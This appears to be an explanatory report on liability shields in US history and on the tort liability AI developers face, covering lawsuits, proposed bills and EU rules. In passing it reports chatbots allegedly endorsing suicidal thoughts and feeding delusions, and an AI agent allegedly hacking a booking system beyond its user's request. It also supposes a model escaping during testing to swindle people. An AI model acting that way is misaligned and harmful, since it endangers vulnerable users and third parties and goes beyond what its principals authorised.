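The immediate threat to online services was a 1995 ruling by one New York trial judge that Prodigy, an early service, could be liable for an anonymous message accusing a brokerage of fraud. He treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some offensive messages. Another court had earlier ruled that CompuServe, which did not review messages before they appeared, was not liable. Together, the decisions gave services a reason to ignore what their users posted.

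Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of what someone else posts. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) arose after an anonymous user advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received many angry calls and death threats. He complained to America Online, but more advertisements appeared. A federal appeals court applied the shield even though America Online knew about the messages, and Zeran recovered nothing from the company. Whether an AI model's output counts as someone else's is a separate question.

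The law professor Anupam Chander used the subsidy thesis to defend this approach in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014). He argued that American judges and legislators had helped internet companies in the 1990s much as their nineteenth-century predecessors had helped industry. Europe and Asia made online services liable for more of what their users did, and had stricter copyright and privacy rules. American companies could experiment at home and then expand abroad. A service with millions of users can't check every message, so without a shield it might have to delete anything that drew a complaint.

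Chander is probably right that the law helped, but his comparison can't isolate the effect of Section 230. American companies also had more venture capital and a huge domestic market, and he partly credits copyright and privacy law. Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) extends the argument to other innovative technologies with limited liability, such as COVID vaccines and rocket launches. These successes don't prove that the shields caused them, and small aircraft had only a modest revival with a shield of their own.

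Critics of Section 230 argue that people like Zeran bore the losses from this growth, though no one has totaled those losses. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick complained repeatedly to Grindr and then sued it, but a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2019, largely because of Section 230. Victims can still sue the person responsible, but that person may be anonymous or have no money.

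### Guns

Around 2000, dozens of cities were suing gun makers over the costs of gun violence. Courts dismissed many of the suits, but defending them was expensive, and tobacco companies had recently agreed to an enormous settlement in similar litigation. *Big Oil Borrowing from Gun Industry’s Playbook*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how the gun lobby asked Congress for immunity and got it without paying a settlement.

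The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products, and it ended pending suits of this kind. Supporters argue that a company that lawfully sells a working gun should not pay for a stranger's crime. The act preserved some claims, including claims over defective guns and claims against companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. It did not create a compensation fund for victims or make their cases easier to prove.

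The exception for knowing violations has weakened the shield. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used a Connecticut marketing law to sue the gun maker Remington, which settled for $73 million in 2022. According to Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch*, ten states have passed laws since 2021 that set standards of conduct for gun companies so that victims can sue violators. In *Trigger Warnings* (2025), the law professor Linda Mullenix expects a revolution in the industry's accountability.

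That may be premature. The Supreme Court rejected a suit by Mexico in 2025, although the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *New ABA Resolution About Civil Liability for Gun Companies* (2026) downplays the decision's effect on other cases. In June 2026 Senator John Cornyn introduced a bill to strengthen the shield, according to The Shooting Wire's *NSSF Praises SHOT Act Introduction to End Frivolous Public Nuisance Lawsuits* (2026).

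### Which shields were fair bargains?

Mullenix has also tried to distinguish principled shields from unprincipled ones in her article *Grand Bargains*, whose abstract is reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Mullenix on Industrywide Legislative Liability Immunity* (2026). She counts the gun makers' act and Section 230 as unprincipled, along with a bill that would protect energy companies from climate lawsuits, which its sponsors modeled on the gun makers' act. She objects that such laws protect industries "without providing countervailing societal benefits."

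Workers' compensation is a clear example of a bargain, since workers gave up most suits but no longer had to prove fault. The five federal statutes compare as follows.

| Statute | What victims lost | What victims got |
|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Claims above the limit | A guaranteed fund and, since 1966, no need to prove fault after a serious accident |
| Vaccine act (1986) | Design claims and many warning claims | A no-fault fund |
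| Aviation act (1994) | Most claims against makers of planes over 18 years old | Nothing |
| Section 230 (1996) | Most claims against services over users' posts | Nothing |
| Gun makers' act (2005) | Most claims over crimes committed with guns | Nothing |

Judged by what victims got, the vaccine act is a real bargain, although it did little for the Bruesewitz family. The Price-Anderson Act serves victims well in an accident like Three Mile Island but poorly in one like Fukushima, the kind its liability limit was meant for. The other three statutes fail by the same measure.

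But "societal benefits" can also mean benefits to everyone else, and by that standard Section 230 does much better than Mullenix allows. Chander can point to services that billions of people use. The aviation act can be credited with some revival in manufacturing. Supporters of the gun makers' act would point to continued access to lawful guns, which benefits only people who value it.

Chander's defense has the same weakness as Earl's opinion in *Losee*, which treated the general good as compensation for the neighbor's wrecked building. Zeran may have found the internet useful, but so did people who never received death threats. The benefits may justify having the industry, but they aren't a reason to leave its victims uncompensated. The vaccine act kept manufacturers in business and compensated many of the injured.

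### Did any shield end when its industry matured?

All five statutes are still in force. The Price-Anderson Act is the only one that Congress passed with an expiration date. Heyes recounts for the Cato Institute that lawmakers expected it to protect an infant industry for ten years. Congress has extended it at least five times, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065. By then it will be 108 years old, slightly more than the 106 years between *Farwell* and the adoption of workers' compensation in Mississippi, the last state to adopt it.

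Judging by the dates Arceneaux and colleagues list, the authority to cover new reactors lapsed before the renewals of 2003 and 2005. The lapse mattered little because existing reactors kept their coverage.

As the nuclear industry matured, it took over the government's share of the cost for large reactors. But reactors under 100 megawatts still have the $560 million limit from 1957, and within it the federal government covers whatever their insurance doesn't. A plant with six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors could carry a single insurance policy of $74 million or less.

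Protections that judges created in the nineteenth century were easier to cut back than those Congress enacted. New York's highest court retreated from *Ryan* within six years. Georgia and Iowa abolished the fellow-servant rule for railroads decades before most states, and New York abandoned the old contract rule for products on its own in 1916. A federal shield usually preempts, or overrides, state law nationwide, so no state can try going without the shield. The gun makers' act left states some room to act, and ten have used it. Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018, but only for claims connected with sex trafficking and prostitution. A reviewer for Jotwell notes that judge-made immunities have dwindled while statutory ones have not.

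The Price-Anderson Act's expiration dates were still useful because they gave Congress regular occasions to require more of the industry. Congress created the reactor owners' pool in the 1975 renewal and raised the maximum contribution from $5 million to $63 million per reactor in the 1988 renewal. The 2021 draft report recommended extending the act for only ten years so that Congress could reconsider it as reactor technology changed, but Congress extended it for forty.

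## What liability do AI developers face now, and what would change it?

Congress has neither given AI developers a shield like any of these five nor written special liability rules for them. As of December 2026, people injured by AI systems in the United States rely mainly on state tort law, the same law that covers saws and steam boilers. The Trump administration supports this approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

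Most plaintiffs will probably have to prove negligence. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports law professor Ryan Calo's view that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. That would be close to Earl's reasoning in *Losee*. Courts also generally reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, and using a chatbot is no longer uncommon.

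### The suits so far

Most of the best-known cases concern chatbots and their users' mental health. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbot characters on the company's app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims against Google, which she accused of supplying a component of the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

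OpenAI faces many more suits. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve of them so that one court could manage them. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026) covers the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in 2025. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a fifteen-year-old.

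Two federal suits involve killings. In one, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case in April 2026. OpenAI had argued only that the family was already suing in state court, so the judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the other suit, which concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025.

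These cases show that a plaintiff can get a claim against an AI developer into court, but they have settled few of the questions that decide who wins.

### Is a model a product?

Courts have traditionally treated software as a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. The *Garcia* judge refused to apply that as a blanket rule, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). She allowed product claims about defects in the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents the decision as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI software as a product. However, the decision is only one trial judge's ruling about a consumer app. A court could treat the app as a product but not the model underneath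 it.

Strict liability applies most fully to manufacturing flaws, which affect some units of a product and not others. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so complaints about AI are nearly always about design or warnings. Schwartz pointed out that courts mostly decide those claims using what is in effect a negligence test, so the "strict liability" label matters less than it seems to.

California, where most of the OpenAI suits are, is a partial exception. Its courts can find a design defective because it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If they instead weigh the design's risks against its benefits, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. That helps plaintiffs who don't know how OpenAI trained its model.

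### What counts as reasonable care?

AI developers are still working out which precautions are effective, whereas a railroad that ran without a spark arrester had left out a known device with a known price. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful developers have to be. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing, as he thinks it has in computer security.

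Developers can be liable even if they take the same precautions as their competitors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for coal barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If an inexpensive test would have revealed a model's dangerous ability, the fact that no other laboratory ran the test is a poor defense.

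Plaintiffs also don't always need to explain what went wrong inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. The jury in *Escola* drew the same inference from an exploding bottle. But the inference works best for accidents that normally happen only when someone is careless, and nobody can yet say that about a chatbot's bad advice.

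### When a user does the harm

Developers can often blame someone else for the harm. OpenAI answered the Raine suit partly by arguing that the boy had misused ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in the Florida State shooting case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

A third party's crime does not automatically end a claim. Courts usually ask whether the defendant should have foreseen that sort of crime, and they also ask whether the defendant owed the victim a duty. In the California therapist case, the duty depended on what the therapist had learned, so what OpenAI knew is likely to matter a great deal. The comparison with the therapist is strong if a user typed out a plan and the company's own filters flagged it, but weak if the user only asked scattered questions about guns.

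Liability is harder to assign when the model itself acts. AI agents are models that carry out tasks for a user, such as browsing websites or running code. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user had not asked for a hack, and presumably neither had the developer. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, and that requirement is difficult to apply to software. Stanciuc quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

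A 2025 California statute, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker calls the statute narrow because it does not create strict liability and defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability. In the fitness case, the developer could still argue that nobody would have expected a booking request to end in a hack, although that argument gets weaker each time an agent does something similar.

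### Losses that are only financial

If an AI agent took a payment company offline for a day and ten thousand shops each lost $500 in sales, the shops would lose $5 million in total but probably couldn't recover any of it from the developer. American courts generally reject negligence claims by strangers who suffered financial loss without personal injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles.

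Judges adopted this no-duty rule because financial losses can spread with no obvious stopping point. Hunt had a similar worry in *Ryan* about fire spreading to a third and fourth house. Under the rule, a railroad that burned a farmer's wheat would have to pay for the wheat but not for the losses of a mill that closed as a result. The rule could matter more for AI than any question about products, because the damage from a cyberattack or a failed trading system may be almost entirely financial, which the developer would not have to pay for.

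### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, and it is hard to identify another provider when ChatGPT writes a paragraph. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is a provider of it, which seems to include a developer whose model composes the text. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations.

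A developer's best argument for immunity under Section 230 is that the model only rearranges material from its users' prompts and other people's writing. This argument has some force when a model quotes a web page, but much less when it encourages a user's delusion. The defendants in *Garcia* did not rely on Section 230. The statute is mostly irrelevant when an agent breaks into a website, because the claim concerns the break-in rather than published content.

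Developers have relied more on the First Amendment. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. OpenAI faces the same dispute in Florida, where a widow argues that free speech can't excuse its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A ruling for OpenAI on this ground would be harder to undo than any statute in this history, because neither Congress nor a state could override it.

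### Two proposed shields

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (S. 2081), introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products to serve clients. Under the bill's text on Congress.wiki, a developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors unless the developer acted recklessly or worse. To qualify, the developer would have to publish the product's known limitations and suitable uses, and keep that information up to date. According to PYMNTS, the developer would also have to release key design specifications and a model card, which describes what a model is for and how it performs. The bill would override state liability rules on the same subject.

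The RISE Act would shift losses from developers to professionals and patients. Suppose a radiologist relies on a model that misses a tumor. Today the patient can sue both the radiologist and the developer. Under the Act, the patient could usually sue only the radiologist, and would get nothing if the radiologist had used the model sensibly, even if the developer had built it carelessly.

The bill is still better designed than most of the shields Congress has enacted. It is a true safe harbor, since the developer earns protection by disclosing information. The radiologist stays liable, so they have a reason to look for a reliable model. Galasso and Luo's work on damages caps suggests that such pressure from users affects what inventors build.

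Illinois Senate Bill 3444 is much cruder. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, the bill would shield a frontier developer from liability for an incident that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer would qualify if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. The protection would include cases in which a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. The bill had no mechanism for enforcing the safety plan.

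Under SB 3444's threshold, a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million in property damage could have owed all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion would have owed nothing. Even the Price-Anderson Act leaves the victims of the largest nuclear accidents a fund to share. SB 3444 would have cut off victims' claims without providing another source of compensation, in the cases where the harm was greatest and strangers were most likely to suffer it. A developer would therefore have had less reason to spend money on preventing a catastrophe than on preventing a moderate accident.

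OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and make them liable when a model seriously harms a child. Weil called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible", and experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. OpenAI later changed its position.

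A rule about misuse can also shield developers from liability. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement that creators should be liable for what they build. If developers were never liable for misuse, the Florida State case would end before anyone examined what OpenAI knew.

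### Preemption, and what it might sweep away

Other proposals would mainly settle whether states or the federal government regulate AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also block some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes the blocked laws as those "targeting the development of AI models".

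Whether such a clause also blocks lawsuits depends on its wording. An ordinary negligence suit relies on a rule that applies to everyone, which isn't obviously a law "targeting" AI. A state statute making AI developers strictly liable probably would count as one, and AB 316 might. On that reading, the draft would leave existing claims alone but prevent the kind of experiment with stricter liability that Iowa and Georgia made with the fellow-servant rule.

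Broader wording could block tort suits. In *Riegel*, the medical device case, the Supreme Court read a ban on state "requirements" to include the duties that judges enforce in tort suits. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website warned that an earlier proposal to stop states from regulating AI would have blocked wrongful death suits over self-driving cars, because "regulating" includes product liability. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

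The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 raises the same issue. Its regulatory provisions would make frontier developers test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). The government could act against a model only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a biological weapon (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). The draft would also override some state laws (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Until it does, nobody can say whether the bill would affect injured people's claims.

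In October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers of consequences if they failed to report incidents promptly. In November it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next twelve months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to the software company Emergent. That advice can't stop private lawsuits. A developer that reports an incident may avoid a fine but still have to pay the people it harmed, and its report could help them prove their case. Companies worried about that may continue to withhold reports.

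### Proposals to make developers pay more

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the U.S. Senate in 2025. It would let injured people and state and federal attorneys general sue under federal law, and it takes a position on most of the disputed points. The *AI LEAD Act* would classify AI systems as products and count financial and reputational injury as harm, so the ten thousand shops might have a claim. A developer would be liable for a defective system even if someone misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The system's design would include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that it never designed a dangerous ability that emerged in training.

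The act mixes two standards of liability. A plaintiff who alleges careless design must normally show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative, much as in ordinary product cases. But a separate clause makes developers strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous "defective condition", whatever care they took, and it does not repeat the alternative-design requirement. Plaintiffs would prefer that clause. Courts would have to decide whether it covers bad designs, which would make the act quite strict, or only something like a manufacturing flaw, which would make the act a modest restatement of current law.

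Two other provisions address problems from earlier industries. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive or unreasonably limit liability, the rule *Henningsen* applied to Chrysler's warranty. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the plaintiff could collect from the deployer, the business that put the system to use. DuPont had faced the reverse problem when it was sued as a supplier because its customer was bankrupt. The act would also set a federal minimum, letting states keep stronger protections.

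Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft, released a much stricter proposal on October 7, 2026. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would hold developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Of all these texts, it would change developers' position the most, because even careful developers would have to account for the accidents that still happen when deciding how many agents to release and what to let them do.

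Hawley has also proposed a narrower bill with Senator Chris Murphy, which would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This negligence rule would be useful mainly for removing doubt about whether developers owe a duty to the victims of a hack. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, though he also praised the common law as already flexible enough to cover AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel as more worried about competition with China.

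A "duty of care" can mean much less than any of this. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block an unsafe model's release, and the bill would override state AI laws. The duty would change who pays for harm if injured people could sue for a breach, but if only an agency could enforce it, it would change who regulates instead. If the bill also displaced state tort claims without letting victims sue for a breach, it would leave them worse off.

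| Proposal | Status | Would it change who pays for harm? |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Senate bill from 2025, not enacted | Yes, it moves losses to professionals and their clients |
| Illinois SB 3444 | State bill from 2026, not expected to pass | Yes, victims of the largest accidents would usually bear their own losses |
| House draft | Released June 2026 | Probably only by blocking stricter state liability laws for AI |
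| Anthropic's bill | Circulated in October 2026, wording under revision | Mainly changes who regulates; the effect on suits depends on the new wording |
| White House advice | Given in November 2026, for twelve months | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from 2025, not enacted | Yes, developers would pay for more kinds of harm |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Yes, developers would pay even when careful |
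| Hawley–Murphy bill | Announced in autumn 2026 | Yes, for hacking that reasonable limits would have prevented |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September 2026, no published text | Only if injured people can sue under it, or lose state claims |

Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse when the new Congress begins. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Trahan plans to pursue her liability proposal, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The proposal is unlikely to become law while President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected mandatory AI rules, can veto it. Supporters could try attaching it to a must-pass bill. For the next year or two, though, judges in cases like the OpenAI suits will probably do more than Congress to decide what developers owe.

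### Europe's new rule for software

The European Union has settled by statute several questions that are still open in American courts. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

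The directive also makes those things easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a plaintiff can have the court presume a defect or a causal link by showing that it is likely. A manufacturer's liability does not shrink when a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. These rules would help a family like the Raines, who have to explain the workings of a model that only OpenAI can inspect.

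The new rule is less strict than it first appears. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts will have to decide what that means for a chatbot. In most cases a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defense that suits a developer whose model behaves in ways nobody expected. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the ten thousand shops would do no better under it than in California. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

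In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of what the first directive leaves out. For claims that depend on fault, it would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims over discrimination or lost money, and many claims against businesses that use AI carelessly, therefore still depend on the separate laws of the 27 EU countries.

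## Do the reasons for sparing railroads apply to AI developers?

Dean Ball compares AI with railroads in *Where We Are Headed*, a 2025 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He lists railroads, telecommunications, electricity and the internet as technologies that support the rest of the economy, and says the United States largely spared their providers from tort liability for what customers did with their services. He expects AI to be just as basic to the economy, and thinks it unreasonable to hold a company like Anthropic liable for everything its customers do.

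But the farmers and brakemen who sued railroads had been harmed by the railroads' own sparks and switches, not by what passengers did after they got off. Ball accepts that AI developers should be liable for equivalent harms, such as when a model escapes during testing and swindles people online. His precedent therefore supports sparing developers when customers misuse a model, but not when the developer's own system does the damage.

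### Benefits that developers can't charge for

The best economic reason for lighter liability is that AI may greatly benefit people who never pay the developer. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence takes more account of such benefits.

In the wheat-field example, the external benefit affected how many trains should run. It can also affect how much care is worth taking. Suppose a developer could make its model refuse all questions about viruses. The block would prevent $10 million of expected harm from misuse, but it would cost the developer $2 million in sales and deprive medical researchers and their patients of $15 million in benefits they don't pay for. The total cost of $17 million exceeds the harm prevented, so the block isn't worth installing. Under strict liability, the developer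 would install it anyway, because it would lose only $2 million in sales and save $10 million in damages. Under negligence, a court could count the $15 million and decide that a reasonable developer would have left the block out. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, which speaks for start-ups, predicts this sort of overblocking if developers have to pay for their users' misconduct.

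AI developers probably create large benefits that they aren't paid for. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), says OpenAI has a little over 100 million paying users, or roughly one for every twelve weekly users.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that the government should reward these benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes. He calls lenient liability a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". Suppose two developers each provide the public with $100 million in benefits they aren't paid for, but the first causes $5 million of harm and the second $80 million. A complete shield from liability is worth sixteen times as much to the second. Congress targeted its support for railroads better by giving them land for laying track,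 since those grants did not increase with the amount of wheat the railroads burned.

Weil goes too far when he writes that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only where the risks exceed the expected benefits. As the wheat-field example showed, strict liability can stop a train that is worth running if outsiders receive part of the benefit. His claim holds only if somebody pays a subsidy to cover that outside benefit. Doing so would be harder for AI than it was for railroads, whose benefits showed up in the price of nearby land, because officials would have to guess which models were doing the public the most good. Open subsidies are still a better tool than a shield from liability, but strict liability without them could stop some AI work worth doing.

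### Would early lawsuits stop a young industry?

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* blames the expansion of liability in the twentieth century for many losses. Malpractice premiums rose 30 percent a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, towns took out diving boards and cancelled recreation programs, and daycare centers struggled to get insurance. The essay calls the whole change a failure but concedes that nobody can say how many lives it saved, so these losses can't be weighed against the benefits.

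His argument about whom plaintiffs sue is stronger. He imagines a struggling company that tells its AI sales agents to be more aggressive, and the agents then defame a competitor. The competitor could sue the company, the start-up that built the agents, or the developer of the underlying model. It will probably sue the developer, which has the most money. Outside investors may pay for the suit in return for a share of the winnings, and they can afford to keep it going for years.

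Ball also compares a developer to a man who finds a spring in a world of apes and sells its water, which gives them human intelligence. He says the man should not have to pay for everything anyone does with that intelligence. But under negligence law, the man would pay only for harms he should have foreseen and could reasonably have prevented. He could not make water that gives the apes intelligence but keeps them from using it for murder. Weil makes a similar point about guns in *Your AI Breaks It?*: no manufacturer can build one that works for defending a home but not for killing someone, while AI developers can and do build safeguards against misuse.

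The vaccine makers are the best precedent for Ball's fear, since Lederle faced possible liability of 200 times its annual sales. Frontier developers have far more money. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It had about $17 billion in revenue that quarter, though 凤凰网 notes that Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities.

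OpenAI is also losing a great deal of money. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes the company as far from profitable. Only an enormous judgment or a loss of investors' confidence would threaten the company, though a supporter of a shield could say that it can't afford lawsuits on top of its losses. If suits cost OpenAI $1 billion a year, that would be about 2 percent of its annualized revenue of $50 billion, and investors are already covering losses more than forty times as large.

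Start-ups have a better claim to be treated as an infant industry. a16z warns that successful suits over misuse could leave the market to a few rich incumbents. It wants lawmakers to consider caps on damages and a deadline for filing suits, and cites the vaccine program and the small-aircraft act as models. The vaccine program helped victims through a compensation fund, but a16z's ten principles do not include one.

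The law can protect start-ups without protecting frontier developers, and it may need to hold those developers liable to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that wants strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI systems, says developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. A start-up in that position would be better off if the developer had to pay for the model's faults.

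### The race with China

In March 2026, the White House released a light-touch framework that would spare developers from liability for misuse. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, finds that its unifying aim is to secure American leadership in AI. The worry behind it is reasonable. If lawsuits slowed American developers and Chinese ones overtook them, Americans would still face the dangers of powerful AI, but from companies they would struggle to sue.

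Weil concedes much of this, including that strict rules might lead developers to move abroad. A foreign developer that injured people in the United States would be liable in principle, but a judgment is worth little if the developer has no assets in the country. He would like a treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments, though he doubts it is feasible.

Railroads offer little evidence on the argument that liability would help foreign competitors, because no foreign railroad could take over the line from Boston to Worcester. Workers' compensation is a closer precedent. The Washington employer who complained in 1911 about competitors in Oregon and Idaho made the same argument about other states. States passed the compensation laws anyway, and nonunion workers seem to have absorbed much of the cost through lower wages. An AI developer would have to pass the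 cost on to customers or investors instead, so the precedent is only mildly reassuring.

The argument also applies to any expense that might slow a developer down, including taxes and electricity bills. If the country needs its developers to move faster, the government can pay for that openly and spread the cost over everyone who benefits, whereas a liability shield would leave the cost with the people who get hurt. It is also unclear whether ordinary liability would slow the leading companies much, since they expect profits large enough to justify their present losses.

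Ball warns that a hostile government could secretly finance lawsuits against American developers, because most American courts do not make plaintiffs reveal who is paying for a suit. A disclosure rule would deal with that problem without limiting victims' claims.

### What would a careful developer have done?

In the second part of his series for Hyperdimensional, Ball explains that software companies have largely escaped tort suits, partly because lawyers have trouble saying what a careful programmer would do. He expects AI to bring more such suits, even without new liability laws. In *Where We Are Headed* he imagines a lawyer questioning a developer in front of a jury. The company admits that it can't predict exactly what its model will do, that it doesn't fully understand how the model works, and that it knew about the risks, because it had published a plan for managing them. Ball thinks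 jurors would sympathize more with the injured person in the courtroom than with the millions of people who each benefit a little. One judge's ruling could then set policy for the industry without anyone having voted for it.

That last complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the judges who favored industry, since nobody voted for Shaw's rule in *Farwell* either.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, agree that the law is uncertain. Courts often decide whether a developer is liable for misuse by asking if it was foreseeable, a flexible idea that can hide a judgment about what seems fair. Different states may reach different answers, and a final judgment can take years or even decades. They would prefer regulation, with tort law filling the gaps until it arrives.

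Weil concludes instead that if courts can't tell what reasonable care is, they can adopt strict liability, which doesn't require them to decide. He also thinks the question of reasonable care is too narrow, since courts judge how people drive but not whether they should have made the trip. In a post for the research institute LawAI, he expects courts likewise to ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, but probably not whether it should have released a model that nobody knows how to make safe. A developer could then follow every best practice, take an enormous risk, and owe nothing for the harm that resulted. Strict liability would make it pay for that harm and give it a reason to invent better precautions than the established ones.

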